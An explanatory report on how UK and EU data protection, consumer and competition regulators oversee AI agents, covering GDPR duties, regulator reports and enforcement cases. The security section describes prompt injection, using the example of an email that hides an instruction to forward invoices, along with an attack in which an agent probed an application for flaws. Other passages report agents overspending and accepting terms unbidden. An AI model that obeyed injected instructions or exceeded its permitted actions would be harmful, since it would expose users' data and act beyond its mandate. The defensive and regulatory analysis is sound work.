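# How existing data protection, consumer and competition regulators oversee AI agents

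## What are AI agents, and why did existing regulators reach them first?

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions, in software or in the physical world, to reach a goal with limited human supervision. The first public bodies to oversee agents have mostly been existing data protection, consumer and competition authorities, applying laws that predate the wide use of agents.

Most of today's agents are built around a large language model, the same kind of statistical text model behind chatbots. Agents differ from chatbots in the equipment around the model. According to a January 2026 report by the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), engineers connect the model to databases, a memory, other programs and ways of acting on the world. The resulting system can take in messy information, make a plan, carry it out and, to some extent, learn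 from the results.

Someone might type: "Book me two nights in Lisbon next week for under £500, pay for it, and send the details to my sister." A chatbot replies with text. It may suggest flights and hotels and draft a message to the sister, but the person still has to make the bookings, accept the terms, pay and send the message. An agent searches several travel sites, rules out whatever is over budget, picks a flight and a room, accepts both companies' terms, gives them the traveller's name and passport number, pays, and emails the sister. If the hotel sells out halfway through, the agent looks for another. Four UK regulators coordinate through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). Its paper *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026) discusses sequences like this one and raises the concern that an agent can run through the steps so fast that the user never experiences accepting the terms,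 or sharing the data, as a separate decision.

Regulators do not fully agree on what counts as an AI agent. The ICO excluded chatbots that vendors sell as "agents" but that have no connection to outside tools. The DRCF added that searching the internet does not make a system an agent either, since many chatbots do that; the system has to use what it finds in a loop of planning and acting. But the DRCF also included systems with no language model, such as recommender systems, which the ICO mostly leaves aside. The difference matters little here, because the laws in question do not depend on whether a product counts as an agent.

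Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt judge in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that agents have entered the mainstream, and that people now use them widely to produce software, conduct business and automate everyday personal tasks. Businesses adopted agents earlier than consumers. The DRCF gives the example of the insurer Allianz, which has seven specialised agents working together on a single claim for spoiled food. In March 2026 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) reported in *Agentic AI and consumers* that companies were using agents for customer service, refunds, sales and internal IT, mostly within tight limits, while shoppers had early tools that could search, compare and start a simple purchase once the user confirmed it. That description is nine months old, and the field changes quickly.

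An agent's mistake can be a completed transaction that somebody has to answer for, whereas a chatbot's mistake is a wrong sentence that a person may or may not act on. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment, involving trivial sums, in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office vending machine. Claude found suppliers and adjusted the stock to what staff wanted, but it also sold novelty metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them. An improved version did much better in Anthropic's offices. When the Wall Street Journal tried that version in its newsroom, it lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

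### Who answers for an agent

An agent has no legal personality, however independently it operates, as the law firm Burges Salmon notes in its summary of the ICO's report. The law therefore applies to the people and companies around the agent, and two pairs of terms describe them.

The developer builds the model or the agent, and the deployer uses it in its own business or service. If a travel company offers the Lisbon agent to its customers and rents the underlying model from an AI laboratory, the laboratory is a developer and the travel company is a deployer. Often another firm between them turns the model into a finished product.

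Data protection law separately distinguishes the controller, which decides why and how personal data are used, from the processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. The travel company would normally be the controller of the passport number. The laboratory is a processor if it only runs the model on the travel company's instructions. If it also keeps the conversations to train its next model, it becomes a controller for that use, because the purpose is its own. A developer may therefore be a processor, a controller or both, so commercial roles don't determine data protection roles. The ICO lists the difficulty of settling these roles along the supply chain first among the new risks from agents.

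Consumer law is more direct about who is responsible. The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) says businesses are responsible for an agent as they would be for an employee, even when another company designed or supplied it, so a travel company could not defend itself by blaming the AI developer.

### The three mandates

A regulator's mandate defines which harms and firms it oversees and what powers the law gives it. Data protection, consumer and competition regulators have different mandates, and the Lisbon booking could fall under any of them.

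**Data protection authorities** exist to prevent the misuse of information about people: collecting more than a task needs, using it for something else, leaking it, or making serious automated decisions about someone without proper safeguards. They can act when a case involves personal data, meaning any information that relates to an identifiable person. This threshold is low, and a passport number alone would meet it. The DRCF notes that if an agent has access to a database containing personal data, data protection duties apply to that processing.

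The main statute is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. The UK has its own version, the UK GDPR. Regulators can demand information, order a company to change its practices, restrict or ban its processing of personal data, and impose fines. Article 83 of the UK text, *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), caps fines at £17.5 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaching the basic principles, people's rights or the regulator's orders. A lower cap of £8.7 million or 2% applies to breaches of duties such as keeping data secure. In the EU, the upper limit is €20 million or 4%, according to the law firm Bird & Bird's guide to the GDPR. For an agent, an order to stop processing may matter more than a fine, because a booking agent that can't process personal data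 can't make bookings.

**Consumer authorities** exist to stop traders from deceiving or coercing the people who buy from them. *Consumer Rights and Algorithms* (Dickinson, 2025) describes the wrong as "the usurpation of the consumer's autonomy". The usual test for deception is whether a practice would be likely to mislead an ordinary person, defined in the United States as a "reasonable consumer" and in the EU as an "average consumer" who is fairly well informed and observant. The Lisbon agent would raise a consumer problem if it quoted a price without the unavoidable charges, or recommended a hotel because of an undisclosed commission. These authorities have jurisdiction when a trader deals with a consumer, so an agent that one company uses to buy from another would mostly fall outside it.

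In the UK, the CMA does this work. It can investigate, decide for itself that a company has broken consumer law, order changes, fine the company up to 10% of worldwide turnover and make it compensate customers. It can also go to court, as can local trading standards officers and some sector regulators.

**Competition authorities** protect rivalry between firms, which in turn protects prices, quality and choice. Their cases concern markets where companies coordinate when they should compete, or where a dominant company shuts rivals out. These cases don't have to involve personal data or a deceived customer. If the agent's owner controlled a large share of travel bookings and steered everyone away from competing sites, that could be a competition matter even if every traveller was content with the room.

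The CMA also enforces competition law in the UK, just as the Federal Trade Commission handles both consumer protection and competition in the United States. Under the Competition Act 1998, the CMA can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, and the European Commission has the same limit under EU competition law. The CMA can also investigate a whole market without accusing anyone of a breach. Since 2025, it has been able to designate a company with substantial and entrenched power in a digital activity as having "strategic market status", then impose remedies for conduct such as favouring its own products.

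A company with £10 billion in turnover can be fined up to £400 million for one serious breach of the UK GDPR, and up to £1 billion for a breach of consumer or competition law. These maximums do not show how often regulators impose fines close to them.

### Why these regulators came first

UK regulators published three documents on AI agents in the first three months of 2026. The ICO's report came out in January, making it the first data protection regulator to tackle agents, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *The Future Of Agentic AI And Its Data Protection Implications*. The CMA's guidance for businesses followed on 9 March and the DRCF's joint paper on 31 March. Only the CMA's document is guidance. The ICO called its report early thinking, and the DRCF warned readers not to take its paper as policy. Still, the DRCF's four members (the ICO, the CMA, the financial regulator and the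 communications regulator Ofcom) agreed on the central point that agents "do not fall outside existing UK regimes", a position they could take without a new statute.

Existing regulators reached AI agents first because legislators had drafted the older laws around harms, without reference to any technology. Dickinson traces consumer law back to fifteenth-century English disputes over undelivered sacks of wool and casks of spoiled wine, and argues that its principle has never depended on the goods or the seller's methods. The CMA applies the same reasoning to agents. It has acted against websites that used false urgency to hurry buyers, and it treats a misleading agent as another way to produce the same effect. The GDPR likewise applies to the processing of personal data, whatever software is used. Competition law holds a company responsible for its commercial conduct, and the CMA has told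 businesses that they remain responsible for prices that an AI system helps to set.

These authorities also had staff and legal powers in place. The ICO's remit covers the whole economy, including the public sector. The CMA had studied algorithms for years, and in April 2025, just before agents began to spread, it gained the power to rule on consumer cases without going to court.

New law takes longer to put in place. The European Commission proposed the AI Act, the EU's dedicated law on AI, in April 2021. It entered into force in August 2024, and in June 2026 the EU gave final approval to delaying its duties for high-risk systems, until December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others. As Gardhouse and colleagues stress, legislators settled the text before agents were in wide use. The Act applies alongside the GDPR and consumer and competition law, and the Commission's AI Office and national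 authorities divide its enforcement between them.

### The UK's deliberate choice

In Britain, existing regulators also came first because the government wanted them to. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) traces this preference to at least 2018, when a House of Lords committee thought existing regulation was sufficient for AI. Ministers later dropped a plan for a new online safety regulator and gave the powers to Ofcom. A 2022 policy paper then stated the general rule that Britain should regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself.

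The UK government published the full version in March 2023 as a white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023). It set out five principles: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way for people to contest decisions and get redress. Existing regulators were to apply them, each in its own field, at first without any legal duty. The government ruled out a new AI regulator. It argued that rigid legislation might hold back innovation and make it harder to respond as the technology changed, whereas existing regulators knew their sectors and could fit the principles to each use. A chatbot that summarises an article poses very different risks from one that gives medical advice, though both may run on the same model.

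This argument has some merit. When an AI agent that handles refunds ignores a customer's statutory rights, the problem is about refunds, and an official who has worked on refunds for ten years is well placed to spot it. But the government also conceded in the white paper that some risks arise across regulators' remits or in the gaps between them, that some regulators had little access to AI expertise, and that others might stretch their remits to fill a gap and add to the confusion. The BBC's *UK rules out new AI regulator* noted that the regulators would have to rely on existing laws without new powers, and quoted Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, who warned of "significant gaps".

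The Labour government elected in 2024 promised to legislate for the most advanced AI development, but Ritchie and colleagues found in 2025 that it had not yet done so. The law firm Ashurst's *United Kingdom* (2025) described a mood that still favoured light-touch legislation, and Britain still had no dedicated AI act in late 2026. Agents were therefore covered by a policy that ministers had settled in 2023 for AI in general, when the AI systems the public knew mostly answered questions.

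### First, but adequate?

Existing regulators reached AI agents first because their laws were broad and already in force, which doesn't establish that they are good overseers. A broad law can cover an agent on paper while the regulator has no practical way to find out what the agent did. The CMA wrote in March 2026 that agents raise new questions about whether current consumer protection tools are fit for purpose. Lawyers at the blog Inside Privacy asked whether legal frameworks built for human decision-makers can apply coherently to machines that operate so independently. The DRCF set aside broader societal and environmental harms because they lie outside its members' remits.

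Whether these authorities are adequate therefore depends on more than the wording of their statutes. The harm has to fall within a regulator's mandate. The regulator's staff have to be able to reconstruct a chain of actions that may have taken seconds and run through several companies' systems, and do so soon enough to stop the harm. When a case involves several regulators or countries, the regulators have to agree on who leads. There are already years of evidence on how this works across countries, because the GDPR's "one-stop-shop" rule puts one national authority in charge of each cross-border case.

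## What does data protection law require of an agent?

Data protection law has no separate rules for AI agents. A company that uses an agent has the same duties as one whose staff do the work. It needs a purpose and a legal basis for using personal data, and it may use only the data that the purpose requires. It must also keep the data accurate and secure, and be accountable to the people the data describe. Agents make these duties harder to meet because they choose for themselves which messages to open, which outside services to call and what information to store.

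Two regulators have written at length about data protection and agents. The ICO's January report, which isn't guidance, looks two to five years ahead. It followed a promise in the ICO's June 2025 strategy to work on agents, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), issued in February by Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, is for organisations that are installing agents now, and about a quarter of it covers safeguards. The Irish authority has also issued a statement on agents, and the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which joins the EU's national authorities, has worked with the European Commission on joint guidelines about the AI Act and the GDPR.

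An example shows where the duties apply. A lettings company has offices in Madrid and London. Ana, an employee, connects an assistant to her work email and tells it to deal with offers on a two-bedroom flat. A man emails an offer slightly below the asking rent and mentions that he wants to move soon because his partner has started treatment at a nearby hospital. The assistant reads the message, searches the mailbox for anything else about him, asks an outside tenant-checking service for his record, and sends him a polite refusal. This takes less than a minute, and Ana doesn't look at the exchange until the evening.

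### Before the assistant opens a message

The lettings company is the controller, and neither the AEPD nor the ICO accepts that an agent takes over part of that role, the choice of means, by picking its own tools. The AEPD treats the agent itself as a means, so the company chose the means when it picked an agent for the job. The ICO concedes in *Data protection and privacy risks*, the legal chapter of its report, that developers and deployers lose some control as agents become more independent. But they still decide whether to deploy an agent and how much risk to accept.

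If Ana connected the assistant to her private account instead, she would have no GDPR duties to the people who write to her, because the GDPR exempts purely personal or household activity. The exemption doesn't cover the company that supplies the assistant. The AEPD's guidelines leave out domestic use, but the ICO treats it as one of the main new risks, because a useful personal assistant may need someone's messages, calendar, accounts and even identity documents, and all of that ends up with one provider. The ICO also doubts that ordinary users have the skills to govern an agent, so it expects suppliers to do much of that work before selling one.

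At work, the company has to say what the assistant is for. "Handle Ana's email" is too broad to rule anything out, and the ICO warns that organisations may write purposes like this to cover whatever an agent ends up doing. "Assess and answer offers on the flats Ana manages" is better. Looking for an earlier offer from the same man fits that purpose. Retrieving his old complaint about a broken boiler, to judge whether he would be a troublesome tenant, is a new use of the information, which the company would have to justify and tell him about beforehand. An agent with an open-ended goal might well find that use on its own, so the company has to enforce the written purpose with settings that limit which folders and tools the assistant can reach.

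Each use of the data also needs a legal basis. The AEPD reasons that if an agent replaces a clerk and consults exactly the same services, the processing hasn't changed and the company needs no new basis. Any additional processing does need one. Companies often rely on their "legitimate interests", which means they must clearly identify the interest, check that the processing is necessary for it, and weigh it against the interests and rights of the people affected. If Ana would never have searched the mailbox for the man's history, the company has to assess the assistant's search this way.

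The company must carry out a data protection impact assessment before any processing that is likely to create a high risk for people. This is a written study of the risks and how to reduce them. Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, considers agents a new technology but doesn't think every use of one requires an assessment. An assistant that sorts newsletters probably wouldn't need one, while an agent that turns away prospective tenants very probably would. If the company assessed its lettings process when staff answered the emails, the AEPD expects it to review that assessment now that an agent answers them.

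### Reading the mailbox

The GDPR's principle of data minimisation limits processing to what the purpose requires. The easiest way to install an assistant, though, is to give it access to the whole account. It can then read ten thousand messages to check on one applicant, when an employee might open five. The ICO consulted people in the field, who disagreed about how much access agents should have. Many wanted users to choose at the outset what an agent could see, and some of them suggested widening access as the system proved reliable. Others preferred broad access from the start, because context makes an assistant more useful.

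The ICO says organisations should not give an agent access to information just because it might be useful later. It compares this to "least privilege", the security practice of giving each user only the access that a task needs. The AEPD gives the example of an agent checking whether an employee is on a guest list. The agent could download the list and process everyone's details, or it could ask the organiser about that one name. A human assistant would face the same choice. Limiting access can, however, leave an agent without relevant information. If an assistant dealing with a man who wants a flat sees only the current conversation, it will not know that he withdrew from another flat last month.

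The mailbox contains data about people who never chose to deal with the company. Both the applicant, who wrote to Ana, and his partner, who didn't write to anyone, have rights over the data that describe them. An organisation that obtains personal data from someone else must normally inform the person within a reasonable period, at most a month under the GDPR, unless this would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. The company can put a notice in its automatic reply to the applicant, but it has no sensible way to reach the partner, so it would have to rely on the exception. The ICO calls it "invisible processing" when people can't exercise their rights because they don't know that anyone holds their data.

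The mention of hospital treatment is also a problem because health data belong to the "special categories" that Article 9 of the GDPR forbids organisations to process unless a listed condition applies, such as explicit consent. The company didn't ask for this information and has no use for it, but the assistant has read it. The ICO adds that agents may infer such facts from ordinary information, and expects organisations to assess that possibility in advance. They then need a valid condition, or technical limits that stop the agent from inferring or using the information. Consent is unrealistic here, because it would have to come from someone the company has never spoken to. Filtering is more promising. The AEPD suggests that small language models could clean and minimise data between the steps of a task.

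The assistant may also keep what it reads. The AEPD distinguishes an agent's working memory from the logs that people use to supervise it. Long-term working memory can include a continuously updated profile of a user, or past cases that serve as examples for future ones. If the assistant stores this refusal as an example, the applicant's details will influence its answers to other people. A company can keep everything in one store and give the agent access to all of it, or divide the memory by task, case and user. The AEPD recommends at least separating the data by task, partly so that a password supplied for one task doesn't appear in another.

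Logs create a conflict between duties. The company needs them to show what the assistant did, but they also give it a second copy of everyone's messages and a detailed record of how Ana works. If the language model is an outside service, its provider may hold a copy too. The AEPD describes logs both as a data protection safeguard and as a possible route to "hyper-surveillance". Strict deletion dates ease the conflict, but a company that deletes early may be unable to explain a refusal that somebody challenges six months later.

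### Calling outside services

Whether an outside provider is a controller, a processor or neither depends on what the agent sends and receives. The AEPD goes further than the ICO here and works through the types of call. Its analysis would give these results for the lettings company:

| What the assistant does | Provider's role |
|---|---|
| Looks up bus times near the flat, with nothing that identifies a user | None under data protection law |
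| Sends the applicant's email to a translation service | Processor |
| Runs on an agent service that the company rents | Processor |
| Obtains the applicant's record from a tenant-checking service | Separate controller |

The company's obligations depend on the role of each service its agent uses. If the service is a processor, the company needs a contract with it that meets Article 28 of the GDPR. If the service is another controller, the company must be entitled to exchange data with it. If the provider is outside Europe, the rules on international transfers also apply. A company can prepare for the services it knows about, but it can't have a contract ready with a service that its agent has only just found.

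The AEPD requires the controller to document the data flows and identify each third party's role. In practice, that means restricting the agent to an approved list of services, one of the safeguards in the guidelines. The restriction is workable, but it removes some of the freedom that distinguishes an agent from older automation.

An agent can also create legal relationships that nobody intended. To read a web page, it may click through a cookie banner or accept the site's terms, and so give consent or enter into a contract in Ana's name. The AEPD says companies should not let agents give consent automatically without some control.

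### When one mistake becomes several

Suppose the tenant-checking service returns the record of another man who has the applicant's name and owes rent. Ana might have noticed the wrong date of birth, but the assistant notes that the applicant owes rent, refuses him, and passes the note to a second agent that handles the company's other flats. Personal data must be accurate, and UK law defines inaccurate data as "incorrect or misleading as to any matter of fact".

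The ICO illustrates this problem with a lettings company. Today's systems may use sources that the company has approved, but a future agent could gather information from a vast number of data sets and add its own inferences, making the original error hard to find and correct. The ICO also warns of "cascading hallucinations", in which a model generates a plausible but false fact and then spreads it through databases and other agents. The AEPD calls the wider phenomenon "compounding errors". For example, an agent writes a poor database query, treats the incomplete result as complete, draws a false conclusion and acts on it. Even a system that gets each step right 98% of the time will complete twenty steps without a mistake only about 67% of the time, if errors are independent.

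The regulators differ on how far a company can prevent an agent from behaving unpredictably. The AEPD maintains that agents behave this way because they are built without enough control over their sources, services, software versions and memory, not because unpredictability is inherent in them. The ICO thinks that the more independent an agent is, the harder it is to specify what it should do, so it may misread instructions or act unexpectedly.

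The AEPD and the ICO could judge the same erratic agent differently in an investigation. The AEPD treats erratic behaviour as a sign of poor design by the controller, while the ICO's view leaves more room for a company that took reasonable care and still didn't foresee what happened. The AEPD's position fits the GDPR better, because the law requires controllers to be able to demonstrate compliance. However, it is more convincing for an agent with five approved tools than for one with unrestricted web access. The AEPD itself accepts that complexity makes control harder, and that testing before release becomes less reliable when the same input can produce different actions.

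### Declining the offer

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Whether an agent's refusal breaks this rule depends on how serious its effects are and how much a human was involved.

Most of what an agent does falls below the threshold. The AEPD gives the example of an agent that selects news and sends summaries to employees according to their stated interests. Turning down a supplier's discount on printer paper wouldn't reach it either. The AEPD identifies significant effects using criteria that European regulators adopted in 2017. A decision may qualify if it could significantly affect someone's circumstances, behaviour or choices, have a prolonged or permanent impact, or lead to exclusion or discrimination. Refusing someone a home plausibly qualifies. Accepting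 the offer probably would too, because a tenancy has legal effects even if the tenant wanted it.

Actions below the threshold can still break other rules. For example, an assistant that emails the wrong attachment can expose confidential data without making a decision about anyone. The AEPD wants companies to cover such actions in their risk management and to make some of them reversible.

The AEPD distinguishes several degrees of human involvement. An agent may propose actions for a human to carry out, work alongside the human, act after consultation or approval, or act while the human only watches. Ana was less involved than any of these, because she was not watching the agent. If she had actually considered the refusal and approved it, the decision would have been hers. Clicking "approve" on forty drafts in two minutes would be hard to defend as meaningful involvement, and the AEPD warns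 that people tend to accept the output of systems that appear to work well.

The decision may also come before the final email. In its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. By the same reasoning, an assistant that receives sixty offers and shows Ana the best ten may already have made an automated decision against the other fifty.

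In Madrid, the company could let the assistant take such decisions only if they were necessary for a contract with the applicant, a law authorised them, or he had explicitly consented. He hasn't consented, no law authorises the decision, and the company would find it hard to argue necessity because Ana could have read the email herself. Even where an exception applies, the company must tell people about the automated decision and explain the logic behind it. If it relies on contract or consent, it must also let them obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the result.

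The UK loosened its restrictions on solely automated decisions in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR. The Act generally lets companies make significant decisions this way if they inform the person, let them comment on and contest the decision, and provide human intervention. A decision is solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved in it. The stricter approach still applies mainly to decisions based wholly or partly on special category data.

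The London office could therefore let the assistant refuse applicants on its own, but the stricter rule applies if the partner's treatment influenced the refusal even slightly. The company may struggle to prove that it had no influence, because the model processed the whole message, including the line about the hospital. The British safeguards also depend on people knowing that they have something to contest, and a man who receives a refusal signed with Ana's name won't ask for a human to review it.

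The ICO has said it will set out its expectations for agents in a code of practice on AI and automated decision-making. The law firm Howes Percival reported that the regulator also intended to consult during 2026 on draft guidance reflecting the new Act.

If the applicant asks why the company refused him, he has the right to see his data, to have mistakes corrected and, in some circumstances, to have the data deleted. The company would have to search the mailbox, the assistant's memory, the logs and its processors' records. Correcting the false rent arrears in one place would achieve little if the assistant had already copied them to three others. The AEPD says that companies must build the ability to handle such requests into an agent from the start, and that an access request may also cover the instructions employees type.

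### Security and the first notified breach

An attacker could send Ana an email containing a hidden instruction for her assistant to forward recent invoices to an outside address. This is known as prompt injection, and it can succeed because language models can process such text as a genuine instruction. The GDPR requires security measures appropriate to the risk. The AEPD offers a minimum test called the "Rule of 2", which began as a rule for web browser security in 2021 and has been adapted for agents by Meta, among others.

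The rule concerns three properties: the agent handles input that nobody has vetted, it can reach sensitive information, and it can act automatically. An agent may have any two of these, but should not have all three without human supervision. The AEPD gives the example of an agent that answers email automatically, and concludes that organisations should not allow one with all three properties. Ana's assistant breaks the rule. The simplest fix is for her to approve each message before the assistant sends it. If she reads the messages properly, this would also take the refusal outside Article 22. The AEPD presents the rule as a starting point for cybersecurity, so the duties on accuracy and minimisation still apply.

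In September 2026, the AEPD's *Primera notificación de una brecha de datos personales causada por un ataque* reported that an organisation had notified the regulator of a breach in which the attacker used an AI agent that relied on a well-known language model. The agent searched generic files for weaknesses and logged in. It then searched the application for flaws on its own and found one that allowed it to open invoices and modify personal data. The AEPD did not name the organisation or the model, and noted that the use of a particular model doesn't mean that the model or its provider was compromised.

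The GDPR is of little use against an attacker's agent, since the authority may never learn who ran it. The duties fall on the organisation that held the data, which must protect the data and normally report a breach within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. According to *Spain logs its first data breach by an AI agent* (Constantin, 2026), the AEPD's Francisco Pérez Bes called on organisations to name AI-assisted attacks explicitly in their risk analyses, because a general reference to malware or phishing is no longer enough. He also asked them to review response times, because procedures designed for manual attacks may be too slow against an agent that tests several systems at once. His other request was to pay more attention to digital identities and credentials, which are relevant here because the breach involved a login.

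The AEPD said that a single notification doesn't establish a statistical trend. The affected organisation supplied the facts, and the authority had not yet analysed them. Figures from the AEPD (2026) show 4,494 breach notifications in the twelve months to June 2026, with monthly totals ranging from 176 to 786, so a few attacks by agents wouldn't be visible in the totals. A victim also has to recognise that an agent carried out an attack before reporting it as one, so earlier attacks may have gone unidentified. The authority still took the case as a sign that AI-supported attacks had moved from theory into practice. *La Agencia Española de Protección de Datos notifica el primer ataque ejecutado* (Vázquez Paredes, 2026) reports the authority's view that AI creates no new threats but makes known techniques faster, more adaptable and easier to use at scale.

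### Proposed changes to the GDPR

The EU may soon change some of these rules. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes the package as an attempt to cut companies' compliance costs. The part that delays duties under the AI Act is already in force. The member states agreed their negotiating position on the data protection part in the Council of the EU on 21 October 2026, but that part is not yet in force.

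The Council's text would add an article to the GDPR confirming that companies may rely on legitimate interests when they process personal data to develop or operate an AI system. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Daten-Omnibus* that many AI providers already use this basis for training, but that its legality has been disputed. The word "operate" matters most for agents, because it would extend the article beyond training the model to the assistant reading Ana's mailbox. The lettings company would have a firmer legal basis, but it would still have to limit the data it uses and correct the false arrears.

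The Commission's original proposal also rewords Article 22 so that a company could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. This would remove the main obstacle to using the contract exception in Madrid.

Supporters present the package as simplification. The Irish minister Helen McEntee, whose government led the Council's negotiations, said it would maintain "high standards for data privacy" (The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, 2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the Council decided to keep the GDPR's current definition of personal data. The law would therefore continue to apply to agents as widely as it does now. Rudl judges in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) that the Council makes data easier to use, often at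 the expense of data protection. The campaign group noyb goes further in *AI* (2026) and sees "massive loopholes for AI". The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027 and must then agree a final text with the Council.

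## How have data protection authorities acted against AI companies?

Data protection authorities have applied the GDPR to generative AI companies since early 2023. They have used three tools: talks with a company before it launches a product, emergency orders to stop using personal data, and formal inquiries that can end in a fine. Talks have covered by far the most products. Emergency orders have brought the quickest changes, sometimes within days. Formal inquiries can take years, and a court may overturn the result.

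Most of the cases below concern chatbots or the training of their underlying models. Three concern agents, and Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) handled all three by talking to the companies.

### Talks before launch

Many of the largest technology companies have their EU headquarters in Ireland, so Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) is their lead authority, in charge of cross-border cases. A company planning a new product can brief the DPC, send in its impact assessment and answer questions. The DPC then sets out its concerns and recommends changes. The DPC's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes this work as voluntary and distinct from formal inquiries. The aim is to influence the design before the product processes anyone's data.

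One of these products was ChatGPT Agent, which can compare flight prices or book a restaurant table. According to the Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025*, OpenAI told the regulator in February 2025 that it planned to launch the agent in the EU. OpenAI had trained it to ask the user before taking significant steps such as completing a booking. DPC staff read the impact assessment and asked for a technical demonstration of the back end so that they could see the safeguards. OpenAI then rewrote its help page on safety and privacy, linked to it from the screens that introduce the agent, and added a notice telling users to monitor the agent because they were giving it significant authority. It launched the agent in the EU in July.

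All of those changes concern what OpenAI tells its users. The Spanish authority's guidelines place much of the risk in what an agent can open, remember or pass to other services, and none of the changes limits this. OpenAI's existing limits may have been adequate, but the DPC did not publish an assessment of them.

In March 2025 LinkedIn told Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) that it intended to train its own generative models on European members' data from November. After the DPC raised objections, LinkedIn reduced the types of data it would use and shortened the period they would come from. It also improved its measures to exclude under-18s' data and added filters for pages and groups where members might reveal something sensitive, such as trade union activity. LinkedIn had to report within five months of starting the training on how well the safeguards worked.

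The Data Protection Commission (DPC) concluded that no further intervention was necessary for the time being, but wrote that it "has not approved or found compliant" LinkedIn's AI training. The DPC's annual report applies the same reservation to all of its engagements, so a company that follows every recommendation can still face an inquiry later.

### The Irish review of 2021–2025

In September 2026, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) published a review of five years of its work with companies on AI. It had dealt with companies on about 180 AI products and services, ranging from language models and facial recognition to recommender systems and agents (Data Protection Commission, 2026). The companies included Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, TikTok, X and DeepSeek. The DPC describes the growth in AI work as significant and attributes part of it to generative AI. Linkomies reports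 in *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report* that AI accounted for a quarter of the DPC's engagement with companies, and that generative AI accounted for 79% of that quarter, or about a fifth of all the engagement.

The review found recurring problems with the legal basis for training, transparency, data minimisation and the protection of children. According to *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements* (Woollacott, 2026), 72% of the supervision unit's decisions involved transparency. Some companies had a reason to disclose little. For example, explaining how fraud detection works may help fraudsters evade it. The DPC answered that informing people afterwards does not make up for failing to inform them beforehand. It also objected to notices that are hard to find, or that describe features a person never uses. Woollacott adds that the DPC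 expects more cases involving agents.

Most of the engagements ended in recommendations, which don't bind the company. If a company leaves a serious risk unresolved, the Data Protection Commission (DPC) can open an inquiry or ask a court to stop the processing. The DPC says the review shows it is ready to intervene urgently. It also says its supervisors secured "significant improvements" in compliance, but outsiders would need the companies' documents to check this, and most of those are confidential.

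### The December 2026 statement on agents

In November 2026, the DPC asked X to stop training models on information about other people gathered through Grok Bot, its AI agent. The DPC called the practice a serious concern, and X confirmed that it had suspended it, according to EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request*, which relays reporting by POLITICO. Gerke's *Irische Datenschützer stoppen Grok-Training* presents this as the regulator halting the training, but EconoTimes describes a request that X accepted. X had already used the data by then, and pausing further training does not remove what a model has already learned.

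The Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* (2026), issued on 4 December, says that the regulator had spent recent weeks in talks with "a number of global technology companies". Several of them had planned to train their models on data extracted from private messages, which they would access when a user connected an agent to an email or messaging account. Those companies had given clear commitments not to do so.

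The Data Protection Commission (DPC) was concerned about users, whose most private data an agent may reach, and about the people who write to them. Like the applicants who emailed Ana, those people probably don't know that the assistant exists. They have no account with its provider, so they can't turn off training in its settings. The DPC reminds people of their right to opt out, but this helps little if they don't know that a company holds their messages.

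The DPC said that training on private messages does not comply with the GDPR. It said companies may not train on special category data, such as health information, unless they fully comply with the GDPR. Several companies had promised not to use special category data, and talks with the others were continuing.

The statement names no company, and the DPC did not publish the commitments. Telecompaper's *Irish privacy watchdog secures big tech pledge to not train AI* also refers only to "unnamed companies". Users therefore can't tell whether their assistant's provider has made any commitments. It is also unclear how the companies define a private message, whether the commitments cover an agent's summaries of such messages, or when the commitments expire. X was not necessarily among the companies, even though the Grok Bot case came less than three weeks earlier.

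The statement also covers only training. It leaves open whether an agent may read a stranger's message to carry out a task, how long it may keep the contents, and which other services it may send them to. The DPC says it will continue to assess these issues with its European counterparts.

### Emergency orders in Italy

Italy's authority, the Garante, has used its GDPR power to restrict or ban processing more prominently against AI companies than any other authority has. It could act alone because none of the companies had an EU headquarters when it issued its orders, so there was no lead authority to wait for.

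In the first order, issued in February 2023, the Garante told the American company Luka to immediately stop processing Italian users' data through Replika, a chatbot it sells as a virtual friend. The Garante found that the app had no effective age check and could expose children and emotionally vulnerable people to unsuitable replies. It also found no valid legal basis for processing children's data, since children can't normally enter into the contract that Luka seemed to rely on. In April 2025, it fined Luka €5 million and opened a separate investigation into how the company trained the model.

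The ChatGPT order followed on 30 March 2023. Ten days earlier, a fault had exposed the titles of some users' conversations and some subscribers' payment details, but the order went well beyond this fault. The Garante objected that OpenAI had not informed the people whose data it collected for training, appeared to have no legal basis for collecting the data, and did not check users' ages, and that ChatGPT produced false statements about people. OpenAI blocked access to ChatGPT from Italy the next day.

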